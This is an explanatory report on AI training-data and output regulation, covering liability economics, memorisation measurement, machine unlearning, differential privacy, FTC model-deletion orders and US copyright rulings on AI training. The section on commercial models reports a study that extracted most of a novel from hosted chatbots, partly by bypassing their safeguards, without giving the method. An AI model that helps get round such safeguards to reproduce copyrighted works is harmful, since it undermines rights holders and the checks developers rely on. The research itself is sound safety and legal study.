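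The payment for most individual works would be tiny. If a developer shared $5 million among the million photographers, each would receive $5, and the cost of identifying and paying them could use up the money. Collective licensing reduces that cost by letting one body negotiate for many owners. *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news* (Veseling, 2026) reports that the organisation behind Really Simple Licensing, a scheme for publishers, calls AI payments a $100 billion opportunity. The organisation is promoting its own scheme, and nobody has yet shown that developers would pay anything close to that figure. A collective scheme also respects consent only if owners can stay out. A small payment does not address the objection of people like the French designer, who wanted to keep his personal work out of models altogether.

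Solove and Hartzog disagree most deeply with other supporters about consent itself. They call privacy consent "mostly fictional" because people click "accept" without understanding what they are agreeing to. Websites could collect those clicks and sell the data, leaving users as powerless as before. Reddit, for example, began charging for access to its data in 2023. Solove and Hartzog would allow mass scraping of personal data only where it serves the public interest, with safeguards against harm and misuse. Companies could still profit, but they would have to show a wider benefit. This would protect people who never read the terms, but it would let regulators decide on their behalf. Solove and Hartzog admit that people would disagree about what counts as the public interest.

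They also suggest explicit exemptions for academic research and journalism, which would answer the complaint that a consent rule would stop useful work. Rights holders worry about what they call "data laundering", in which a company funds a non-profit to build a dataset for research and then trains a commercial product on it. The U.S. Copyright Office recommended looking past an organisation's non-profit status to the financial relationships and the purpose of each use. If a research exemption used that test, a university could scrape posts to study online harassment, but a company that later wanted to train a chatbot on the same posts would need its own permission.

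## The case for choosing the control by the kind of harm

Some lawyers and economists think lawmakers should decide separately for each kind of harm whether to control training data or outputs. A generated song that copies a hit and a recipe for a nerve agent, for example, differ in how easily anyone can notice the harm and in whether it can be put right afterwards. Much of the reasoning comes from older work on accidents, food and pollution.

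### Noticing a harm and undoing it

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, set out what lawmakers should consider without recommending particular laws. They think rules that act in advance are most valuable when the harm is irreversible or happens too fast for a response, such as a fake video released in the last days of an election. But such rules require lawmakers to predict the harm, and may ban a good deal of harmless activity. If lawmakers wait, they can learn from what goes wrong, but victims bear the loss first and must seek compensation later. That is hardest on people who cannot afford lawyers and on those whose individual losses are too small to justify a lawsuit. Most of the million photographers would be in the second group.

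Curl and Rozenshtein also find that controls early in the supply chain are blunter. If a developer removes virology papers from its training data, it denies the same knowledge to a vaccine researcher and a terrorist. The operator of a hosted service can see each request and may know who sent it, so it can treat the two differently, but only by monitoring its users. Early controls therefore suit material that is harmful in any context, such as child sexual abuse imagery. Later controls are better for something like a fake speech, which could be a deception or a parody.

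Regulators also need to be able to tell whether companies comply. They can easily check whether a developer submitted a model for review, but not whether its internal practices match its public promises. Curl and Rozenshtein cite research on crime which found that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity, so a government may deter more violations by funding detection than by raising fines. Their analysis excludes copyright disputes over training, but violations are hard to detect there too because the evidence is on the developer's machines.

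### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

The economist Steven Shavell compared two ways of making people careful: liability, which lets victims sue after a harm, and regulation, which sets requirements beforehand. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four factors that should decide between them:

- whether the government or the people creating the risk know more about it
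- whether those people could pay for all the harm they cause
- whether they might never face a lawsuit
- how much each system costs to run

He concluded that societies already choose fairly sensibly, leaving ordinary accidents mostly to lawsuits and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment.

Suppose an image generator will reproduce photographs and cost their owners $1,000. Its developer could prevent this by spending $200 to remove duplicate pictures from the training data, a net gain to society of $800. But if the photographers have only a one-in-ten chance of discovering the copying and suing, the developer expects to pay $100, so it saves money by leaving the duplicates in.

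The answer changes as a lawsuit becomes more likely, and it also depends on how much money the developer has:

| Chance of a lawsuit | Expected payment if the developer can pay in full | Expected payment if it has only $300 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100: skips the precaution | $30: skips it |
| 20% | $200: no difference | $60: skips it |
| 50% | $500: takes it | $150: skips it |
| 100% | $1,000: takes it | $300: takes it |

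*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives the general version. A company spends *x* on care, and *p(x)* is the probability that it still causes a harm of size *h*. The socially best level of care minimises *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A company that considers only lawsuits will minimise *x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*, where *q* is the chance of a suit and *y* is what the company owns. The two sums are the same only if a suit is certain and the company can pay in full. Otherwise the company spends too little on care.

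Courts could make up for rare lawsuits by awarding more in each one. If the chance of a lawsuit is one in ten, any award above $2,000 would persuade the developer to remove the duplicates. Statutory damages in American copyright law can raise awards in this way. Larger awards make no difference to a developer that has only $300.

Regulation has a different weakness. The regulator does not know how much risk each company creates, so it sets one standard for all of them. A second developer's smaller model, for example, might cause only $60 of harm. If a rule makes both developers remove duplicates, they spend $400 in total. Without the rule, if the chance of a lawsuit is 50%, the first developer removes its duplicates and the second doesn't, so the total cost is $260, including the remaining harm. If the chance is 10%, neither removes them, and the harm is $1,060. Lawsuits therefore work better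 than the rule at 50% but worse at 10%.

Shavell also considered cases where the regulator knows something companies do not, so a rule can correct for companies that underestimate the danger. This could matter for weapons, since a government may have classified information about which steps terrorists find hardest.

### Which kind of rule to write

If lawsuits are too weak, a regulator has to decide what to require. In 2003 the political scientists Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set out a choice between regulating technology, performance and management. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020) explains that a technology rule specifies the equipment or method a company must use, while a performance rule sets a result and lets the company decide how to reach it. A management rule requires the company to identify its own risks, write a plan for controlling them and follow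 it.

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) applies this framework to AI. A technology rule is suitable when companies are similar and the regulator knows which measure works. A performance rule requires a result that the regulator can define and measure. Management rules suit cases where companies vary too much for a single method and the results are hard to measure. The evidence that management rules work comes from outside AI. Foodborne illness fell after food producers had to write safety plans, and toxic air pollution fell in American states that required companies to plan for preventing it.

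Coglianese and Crum think AI mostly calls for management rules. A ban on using race as a variable, for example, would not stop a model from discriminating by zip code. Likewise, a ban on using artists' names as training metadata might not stop a music model from evoking particular singers. But Coglianese and Crum accept narrow technology rules where the right response is obvious, such as requiring a chatbot to mention a crisis hotline when someone asks about self-harm.

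Performance rules may work better for hosted models than for open-weight ones. A regulator could send a hosted service 10,000 requests for famous songs and count the near copies. The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* explains that measurement becomes difficult when a problem is widely spread, such as when inspectors must monitor hundreds of thousands of smokestacks and pipes. Open-weight models create the same difficulty because anyone who downloads one can run it where regulators can't see the outputs.

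Management rules depend on the company's willingness to look for problems. Google's proposed organisation for frontier models takes this approach. The approach could work for weapons risks, because no developer wants its model to cause a disaster. It is less promising for training on unlicensed novels, which a developer may see as a way to save money.

### Duties at both ends, and what they cost

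The European Union regulates both training data and outputs. Cooper and colleagues explain that EU copyright law lets owners opt out of text and data mining, and that the AI Act's code of practice also calls for developers to reduce the risk of infringing outputs. The Act's transparency duties, which include marking AI-generated content, began to apply in August 2026.

The EU has done less to help people sue. According to *Three Ceilings* (2026), the European Commission formally withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in October 2025, leaving most claims over AI harms to national law. A revised directive on defective products extends strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, to software from December 2026. It covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it offers little to photographers or singers.

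Some AI safety researchers also combine controls, filtering hazardous material out of the training data and adding safeguards later in case the filtering fails. Ansari similarly considers thresholds on training computing power useful for identifying models that need attention, but not sufficient. An ability that would take 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training might take only 10<sup>24</sup> if the model works through each problem many times when someone uses it, and that model would fall below the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>.

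Critics object that duties on both training data and outputs make a developer pay to clear its data and then to filter its outputs, even if one would have prevented the harm. Larger companies can absorb the expense more easily. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, would instead make liability the main tool and divide it carefully between AI developers and deployers.

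Shavell's model partly answers this, because a regulator can set a lower standard if lawsuits are also available. Suppose the law requires both developers to run a basic $20 check that removes only exact duplicates and halves the harm, and the chance of a lawsuit is 50%. The first developer would still cause $500 of harm and expect to pay $250 for it, so it spends another $180 to remove all its duplicates. The second stops at the basic check, leaving $30 of harm. The total cost, including harm, is $250, compared with $400 when a rule makes both developers remove all their duplicates and $260 under lawsuits alone.

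The saving over lawsuits alone is small, and the reply fails if lawsuits are rare. If the chance of a lawsuit is 10%, the first developer expects to pay only $50 after the basic check, so it does no further checking. The total rises to $570, which makes the stricter rule better, and the threat of a lawsuit adds nothing.

Shavell was also comparing a rule with a lawsuit, while the critics are objecting to two rules. A second rule is worth adding only if it stops harms that the first one misses. An output filter can block a request to animate an uploaded photograph, which careful selection of training data would not prevent. But if a developer has licensed every song it trained on, a strict filter against near copies of those songs may add little, unless the licence forbids reproducing them.

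### Predictions for the four domains

**Copyright** should suit lawsuits fairly well. Geddes (*AI Liability for Intellectual Property Harms*, 2024) explains that an owner may have claims against anyone from the dataset's compiler to the user, and often sues the company with the most money. Film and television companies sued Sony over video recorders rather than suing viewers. Sony could not control a recorder after selling it, but the operator of a hosted model can keep blocking requests. Money also makes up for most copyright losses. Claims over training should be harder, because owners need evidence about data they cannot see. Inés, the mystery novelist, has no claim over novels that merely compete with hers, so in Shavell's terms her chance of suing over them is zero.

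**Likeness** is harder because the person who posts an imitation may be anonymous or have no money. Curl and Rozenshtein discuss the accident-law principle of holding the "least-cost avoider" responsible, meaning whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For a cloned voice, this is probably the service that accepts the sample or the platform that spreads the result. A rule about training data would miss any imitation made from an uploaded clip.

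**Privacy** harms are the least suited to individual lawsuits. People seldom learn that a developer has their data, each loss is usually small, and nobody can make a published secret private again. Class actions can help, and Clearview AI, which scraped billions of face images, settled one for $50 million. Still, the theory favours regulators who can inspect a company when it collects the data.

**Dangerous capabilities** are the clearest case for acting in advance, because neither an attacker nor most developers could compensate the victims of a pandemic. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that liability alone is inadequate for the most advanced models, and wants government bodies or neutral experts to check how developers investigate risks. An article on tort law in Lawfare also gives lawsuits a secondary role. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating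 Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator choose between immediate release and a limited trial, and use the trial's results to approve the model or withdraw it. This could work if the developer hosts the model, but nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

| Domain | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Lawsuits make hosted services limit near copies. Claims over training succeed mainly when evidence about the data comes out. | Services keep producing near copies despite lawsuits, or owners regularly win over training without such evidence. |
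| Likeness | Checks by services and removal by platforms do more than rules on training data. Neither does much about imitations made privately on open-weight models. | Leaving a person out of the training data prevents convincing imitations. |
| Privacy | Regulators achieve more when they act at collection than when they order deletion after training. | Developers can reliably remove one person's data from a finished model. |
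| Dangerous capabilities | Lawsuits do little. Output filters can protect hosted models, while open-weight models need controls before release, such as training-data filtering. | Users easily get past the filters on hosted models, or cheaply restore an ability that filtering removed. |

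## Does a trained model still contain its training data, and can it be removed?

Some models retain substantial parts of works they were trained on, which makes it harder to separate rules on training data from rules on outputs. If a model's parameters hold a near copy of a novel, anyone who publishes those parameters may be distributing the novel. An author who wins in court may also want the developer to remove her book from the model, but nobody can do that the way they would delete a file.

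### How memorisation happens

Cooper and Grimmelmann's *The Files are in the Computer* defines memorisation for lawyers. A model has memorised a work if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that particular work. A model that can reproduce the third chapter of one of Inés's novels has memorised that chapter, but learning the conventions of mystery writing from her novels doesn't count as memorising them. On this definition, memorisation happens during training, and prompting only reveals it.

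In its lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, the *New York Times* described giving GPT-4 the start of an article about New York's taxi trade. The model reproduced the next several paragraphs with small changes, such as dropping "signature" from "signature yellow cabs".

A model memorises text through the same small corrections to its parameters that produce the rest of its learning. The training data contains many endings for "In the summer, I like to go to the", so the model learns to give several words some probability. A distinctive sentence that appears on hundreds of web pages always has the same ending, and each repetition adjusts the parameters to make that ending more likely. Between 2021 and 2023, Nicholas Carlini and other computer scientists showed that bigger models reproduce more of their training data, and that longer prompts make them reproduce more of it. Researchers still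 cannot fully explain why a model memorises one passage and not another.

### Measuring the chance of a word-for-word copy

The usual test for memorization gives a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and checks whether it generates the other 50 (about 38 words) exactly. The yes-or-no result doesn't show how likely the model is to produce the passage. Models normally pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt might produce the passage half the time or once in a million tries.

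Newer studies therefore calculate the probability of the whole continuation. They multiply the chance of the first correct token by the chance of the second, given the first, and so on to the fiftieth:

*p = p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>50</sub>*

Small differences per token become enormous over 50 of them:

| Chance of each correct token | Chance of all 50 in a row | Attempts needed on average |
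|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 0.6 | fewer than 2 |
| 0.9 | about 0.005 | about 190 |
| 0.87 | about 0.001 | about 1,000 |
| 0.5 | about 1 in a quadrillion | about a quadrillion |

At most points in ordinary prose, several words could come next, so a model that gives the actual next word a 90% chance fifty times in a row has almost certainly memorised the passage.

Cooper later applied this method to whole books with Lemley and others in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They counted a passage as memorised if a model had at least a 0.1% chance of generating it. To check that this threshold was strict enough, they ran the test on books published after the models' training had ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage in these books had even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being generated.

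The calculation requires the probability that the model assigns to every token. Anyone can get these probabilities from an open-weight model, but hosted services usually don't show them, so outsiders can examine open-weight models far more closely.

### Two hundred books, fourteen models

Cooper and Lemley's team tested 14 open-weight models for memorisation of 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta and others used for training. The researchers drew 100 at random and chose the rest by hand, including bestsellers and books by authors who were suing Meta. They moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time, then calculated what share of the text fell inside at least one memorised continuation.

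Even in Llama 3.1 70B, the Meta model that memorised the most, that share was below 2% for most of the books, but it was 96.3% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The model also memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*, but almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*. The next table uses stricter thresholds than 0.1% and includes Pythia, a smaller model that was also trained on Books3.

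| Model | *Harry Potter*, passages with at least a 1% chance | *Harry Potter*, at least a 50% chance | *Sandman Slim*, at least a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The two Llama models are nearly the same size, so size cannot explain the gap between them. Newer Llama models generally memorised more than older ones of similar size. Google reports the opposite trend for its Gemma models and credits changes in how it trains them. Developers can evidently influence how much a model memorises. Removing duplicates, for example, is one control on training data that directly reduces infringing outputs.

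Leaving a book out of the training data does not keep out passages quoted elsewhere. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, but the model could still continue a few passages in a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, including lines from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, presumably because many websites carry them.

Cooper and colleagues' percentages could mislead in either direction. Someone who wanted to read a novel this way would already need half of it to prompt the model for the other half. But short prompts miss much of what a model can reproduce. The share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* extracted from Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when the researchers lengthened the prompt from 50 tokens to 800. Given only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the same model regenerated almost all of *Harry Potter*, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect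 match.

How much a model memorises varies from book to book, so a court can learn little about one plaintiff's novel from an average. Defendants in copyright cases often cite averages, which are low. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, had memorised about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. Cooper and colleagues think the variation makes class actions over memorisation very difficult, since each author would need her own evidence.

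### Books in commercial models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four hosted models, with their safeguards in place, on thirteen books in August and September 2025. They could not see token probabilities, so they compared the generated text with the real book and counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order.

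| Model | Share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% |

Gemini and Grok continued the text when simply asked to, but the researchers had to bypass safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1. Each figure comes from a single run, and settings differed between models, so the researchers do not rank the models. Most runs recovered 10% of a book or less, though even 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* came to about 3,700 words. As a check, the researchers tried a novel from July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue it.

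GPT-4.1 may have memorised more than its low figure suggests, because it refused to continue after the first chapter and the test could not measure what it would otherwise have reproduced. A test of a hosted service always measures memorisation and safeguards together. Ahmed and colleagues told the companies about their results in September 2025, and the method still worked on some of the systems three months later. By then Anthropic had withdrawn Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its Claude app, so the figures describe the models of 2025.

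Recovering *Harry Potter* from Claude cost about $120, and Cooper and colleagues note that there are easier ways to pirate a book, so few people would get novels this way. The results matter more as evidence about what the model's parameters contain.

### Copies or statistics

OpenAI answered the *Times* by calling the newspaper's prompts "misuse". The economist Tyler Cowen joked that a toothpick infringes too, since someone who measured it precisely enough and translated the number into English could find any article in it. AI companies more often say that parameters hold only "statistical correlations". Google states this position carefully in a footnote to *VaultGemma* (2025), its report on a privacy-protecting model. It denies that a model "contains" a copy of its training data, but says that a model memorises attributes of the data and can, in certain cases, statistically generate some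 of it.

Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that a pattern detailed enough to reproduce a passage is an encoding of that passage. American copyright law defines a copy as an object from which people can perceive or reproduce the work, with a machine's help if necessary. An MP3 file is also a set of numbers that software must turn back into sound.

We can test the toothpick joke by asking where the information comes from. Whoever chooses the measurement on a toothpick has to know the article already. But a few words of prompt recovered 304 pages of *Harry Potter*, and the same kind of prompt recovers nothing distinctive from a book the model wasn't trained on. Cooper and Grimmelmann clearly have the better argument for that novel in that model. For *Sandman Slim* and most of the other books, the companies' description is close to the truth, as far as this method can detect. Whether a model contains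 its training data therefore depends on the work and the model.

Even a copy inside a model may be lawful. Cooper and colleagues think a developer has a good fair-use argument if the model never generates infringing text, but a weaker one if it releases the model itself to the public. If Meta's model was downloaded a million times, which is a conservative guess, Meta could have made a million potentially infringing distributions of *Harry Potter*. They see no good policy reason to treat open-weight developers more harshly, so they suggest that legislators may need to intervene, though perhaps not to protect developers who knowingly raised the risk. Courts have started to reach different answers. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, which was on appeal in January 2026, a German court treated memorised text as a copy. In *Getty v. Stability AI*, the English High Court found no infringing copy in an image model.

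### Taking one work back out

"Machine unlearning" refers to methods that try to take particular information out of a trained model. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, object that the term mixes up removal, which tries to eliminate the effect of certain training data on the parameters, with suppression, which tries to stop the model from generating certain content.

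No particular group of parameters corresponds to the lighthouse photograph, so the only sure way to remove it is to delete it from the dataset and train a new model from scratch. Pretraining BLOOM took three and a half months. A developer could not repeat that for every request, but it could collect requests and retrain occasionally. Some faster methods organise the original training so that a deletion means repeating only part of it, but they don't work on a model already trained in the ordinary way. Others adjust the trained model's parameters and come with a mathematical proof that the result resembles a retrained model, but almost all of these were designed for simpler systems, such as programs that label pictures as cats or dogs.

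Retraining a model without the disputed data may still disappoint the person who asked for it. The image generator CommonCanvas can generate images of Mickey Mouse, even though the only pictures of him in its training data were personal photographs, like those people might take at a theme park. Similarly, if a developer deletes everything about one woman and retrains, the new model has still learned from people like her, and a user who enters her age and address might get a correct guess about her health. That guess would be an inference rather than a leak, but the difference may not matter to her.

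A developer could delete more to be safe. But it might have to remove material on comic books, spiders and people in Spider-Man costumes to be sure the model had lost the character, and the model would get worse at much else.

Suppressing content is cheaper than removing it. The developer trains the model further to avoid the content, or adds a filter. The material may still be in the parameters, though, and a filter has to recognise Spider-Man to block him, so the system as a whole must retain some information about him. Most evaluations of unlearning test only what the model generates, so a model can pass while still containing the material.

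Suppression could therefore satisfy a law that only requires a company to make forbidden outputs rare, but probably not one that requires it to delete the data. It is still disputed whether European data protection law requires deletion from a trained model or only that such outputs be rare. Bogen and colleagues expected the methods to improve but doubted that they would ever achieve full compliance.

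### Training so that no single example leaves a trace

A developer can instead limit memorisation from the start. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one training example can change the finished model. Google applied it to the whole pretraining of VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in 2025.

Training normally combines the corrections from a batch of examples. VaultGemma's training capped the size of each example's correction, then added random noise to the total. The noise would drown out anything useful in a small batch, so the team used about 518,000 text sequences for each update.

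The guarantee compares two training runs. Let *D* be the training data and *D′* the same data with one sequence blanked out. For any set *S* of possible finished models,

*P(model from D is in S) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(model from D′ is in S) + δ*

For VaultGemma, *ε* is at most 2, so *e<sup>ε</sup>* is at most about 7.4, and *δ* is about one in nine billion. If a model trained without a sequence has a one-in-a-billion chance of ending up able to recite it, a model trained with it has at most about a 7.5-in-a-billion chance.

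The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or about 770 words, and treats each repetition separately. For a passage that appears in three sequences, the multiplier rises to *e*<sup>6</sup>, or about 400. The guarantee is still useful for a home address on one or two web pages, but it gives practically no protection to a famous novel that thousands of sites quote. Developers who apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning leave all pretraining data unprotected.

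When Google tested VaultGemma on about a million samples of its training data, it detected no memorisation, whereas every ordinary Gemma model showed some. But VaultGemma is much weaker. It answered 11% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, against 40% for Gemma 3 at the same size, and Google puts it level with ordinary models from about five years earlier. It also makes more factual errors when it writes at length. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that, on AI topics, an average of 43.2% of its statements were accurate, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3. Some of the gap may have other causes, because VaultGemma used the data and training recipe of the older Gemma 2.

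Differential privacy would do little for Inés, because the model could still learn from thousands of mysteries how to write another one.

### Deleting the whole model

A regulator that cannot remove one person's data from a model can order the company to destroy the model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive and unfair business practices, has issued such orders several times.

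The best-known case involved Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, the company told users that it would not apply face recognition to their pictures unless they turned it on, then turned it on automatically for most of them. It also kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum built face-recognition technology from users' pictures and sold it to businesses. The settlement, finalized in May 2021, required the company to delete the former users' photos and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' uploads. The law firm Mintz (2024) reports that the requirement covered anything developed even partly from illegally collected data, that the company had 90 days to comply, and that it confirmed the deletion in January 2022. According to the JOLT Digest, Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the requirement an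 "important course correction" because earlier settlements had let companies keep such algorithms.

A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, lists seven such orders: Cambridge Analytica in 2019, Everalbum in 2021, Weight Watchers in 2022, Ring and Edmodo in 2023, and Rite Aid and Avast in 2024. Counts differ slightly, and Mintz's omits Ring. None of the seven concerned a general-purpose generative model.

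The FTC's limited powers are one reason there have been so few full model deletions. The United States has no general federal privacy law, and CyberScoop noted that two of the first five deletions relied on a children's privacy law. Other cases, like Everalbum's, were based on a company breaking its own promises. A developer that scrapes web pages without promising anything to the people who wrote them is harder for the FTC to pursue.

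Deletion can also be disproportionate to the violation. If a developer obtained one training photograph in a million unlawfully, an order to destroy the model would destroy what it learned from the other 999,999. According to Jotwell's review, Wilf-Townsend (2025) acknowledges the benefits of these orders in *The Deletion Remedy* but criticises this kind of consequence. Christina Lee argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* that regulators should ask whether deletion responds to the harm and how it affects everyone along the supply chain, which would include businesses that have built products on the model.

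The most recent deletion followed an FTC case against the dating site OkCupid, which in 2014 gave the AI company Clarifai about three million users' photos. Clarifai used them to train face-recognition models. The FTC settled with OkCupid and its affiliate Match in March 2026, and the order bars them from misrepresenting how they handle personal data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026). The order carried no fine, and the FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). Clarifai nevertheless told the agency in April that it had deleted the photos and the models, as Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reported. It had held the photos for about twelve years, and deleting the models could not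 undo how people had used them in that time.

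## Is copying for training itself unlawful? The copyright rulings

The FTC ordered companies to delete models mostly because they had broken promises about people's data. Copyright owners have asked the courts a broader question, whether a developer breaks the law by copying their works for training even if no user ever sees a copy.

American judges decide whether copying for training is lawful by applying fair use, and two of its four factors have mattered most in AI cases. One is whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose and doesn't simply replace the original. The other is whether it harms the market for the work. A judge can hardly assess either without looking at what the developer built, so a lawsuit over training data usually becomes partly a lawsuit over the product. Most American rulings so far came at summary judgment, where a judge decides without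 a trial because nobody disputes the important facts.

### A search engine trained on Westlaw's summaries

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, which publishes court opinions with headnotes, which are short summaries of each opinion's legal points. Nobody owns the opinions, but Westlaw's editors write the headnotes and link each one to the passage it summarises. After Thomson Reuters refused it a licence, Ross Intelligence set out to build a search engine that would answer lawyers' questions with passages from about ten million opinions.

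Ross hired LegalEase Solutions to produce training material, a process Montgomery-Reeves (2026) described in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, her opinion for the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court. LegalEase wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from opinions. The writers labelled every passage as great, good, topical or irrelevant, so that the program could learn which passages answer which questions. They took many of the questions from headnotes because that was easy, and the "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross therefore benefited from the editors' judgement about which passage mattered as well as from their wording.

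The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, at first left fair use to a jury, but in *Memorandum Opinion* (Bibas, 2025) he changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters. Ross's own expert had picked out 2,830 headnotes that closely matched the memo questions but differed from the opinions. Bibas compared the texts and found that any reasonable juror would conclude that LegalEase had copied 2,243 of them. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit agreed, holding that copyright protected those 2,243 headnotes and that Ross's use of them was not fair.

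Ross argued that customers never saw the headnotes, since its search engine displayed only passages from public judicial opinions. This argument is close to Sag's defence of non-expressive use. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), the judges accepted that training was an "intermediate step" that arguably made the use slightly different, but they called the use "minimally transformative at best". Ross had used the headnotes to build a product with the same purpose as Westlaw's, helping lawyers find law.

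Ross relied on the cases that had allowed Google to scan library books and games companies to copy code. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains why the judges distinguished those cases. Google's book search served a different purpose from reading and could lead people to buy the books, while Ross hoped to replace Westlaw. The games companies had to copy code to reach the parts that copyright does not protect, but Ross could have written its questions from the free opinions. The court held that "ease is not a justification for copying". One of the judges, Emil Bove, had raised the same point at the hearing, according to MLex's *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use not copyrightability*.

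Brinsa describes the court's footnote about Ross's attempts to get into Westlaw, including with the login of a law firm that had invested in Ross. The judges thought these attempts counted against the company if good faith still matters to fair use.

The reasoning in these rulings depends far more on the product than on the training. If Ross had used the same headnotes to build a tool that detects plagiarism in legal briefs, it would probably have had a much better case.

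### Two readings of the Ross decision

The judges noted that Ross's system did not generate text. But lawyers expect the parties in generative AI cases to test how far the court's reasoning extends, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

Rights holders think the fair use analysis in *Thomson Reuters* applies broadly. The Copyright Alliance makes this argument in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026). On this reading, if a company trains a music generator on recordings and then sells background music to advertisers who used to license recordings, it can no longer win simply by showing that the public never saw the copies.

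Authors Alliance, a group that promotes wide access to authors' work, thinks the court went wrong before it reached fair use. Its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the judges' treatment of merger. Under this doctrine, copyright does not protect the wording of an idea that people can express in only a few ways, because whoever owned the words would also own the idea. A one-sentence statement of a legal rule may be such a case. If so, Ross copied nothing protected and did not need a fair use defence.

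The group also calls the ruling a disservice to fair use. It had warned the court in a brief that the trial judge's reasoning could discourage artists from sketching famous paintings and researchers from copying texts to extract facts, according to IPWatchdog's *Amici Back AI Company's Third Circuit Appeal of Summary Judgment* (2025). Sag's criticism of the 2025 ruling was narrower. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), he found it puzzling that Bibas saw nothing transformative in a system whose results did not reproduce the headnotes.

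The central question for generative AI is how to describe a product's purpose. Ross's search engine did one thing, so the court could compare it directly with Westlaw. A chatbot trained on Inés's mysteries can write mysteries, but it can also summarise contracts and plan holidays. Its purpose will seem new to a judge who looks at the whole product, but a judge who looks only at its fiction may see a competitor. The Third Circuit had no reason to decide which approach is right.

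The decision may not be final. In early November 2026, Ross asked all the Third Circuit's judges to reconsider it, arguing that "the panel asked the wrong question" throughout, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

### Anthropic's library of books

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco issued the leading American rulings on generative models, deciding similar cases within two days of each other.

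In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The company had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites such as Library Genesis. Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept the digital files in a central library and drew on them for training.

Judge William Alsup assessed these acts separately. He held that training was fair use, calling it "exceedingly transformative". Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because Anthropic had replaced each paper copy with a more convenient digital one and had not shared the scans. But he refused to excuse the pirated library. Anthropic had meant to keep those books permanently, whether or not it trained on them, and he saw no reason why a later fair use should justify pirating books that the company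 could have bought.

The plaintiffs also argued that Claude would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that schools teach children to write well, and held that copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition.

Outputs still mattered to his ruling. The authors did not claim that Claude had given any user a copy of their work, and Anthropic had placed filters between the model and its users. Alsup wrote that the case would have been different if users had received infringing text. His ruling therefore does not cover a developer whose product regularly reproduces books.

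The piracy claim was going to trial, and Alsup had certified a class of authors and publishers for it, when Anthropic agreed to the $1.5 billion settlement. American law allows damages of between $750 and $150,000 for each registered work that someone wilfully copies, so damages for the 482,460 works could have been anywhere from about $362 million to $72 billion. The settlement was roughly four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum.

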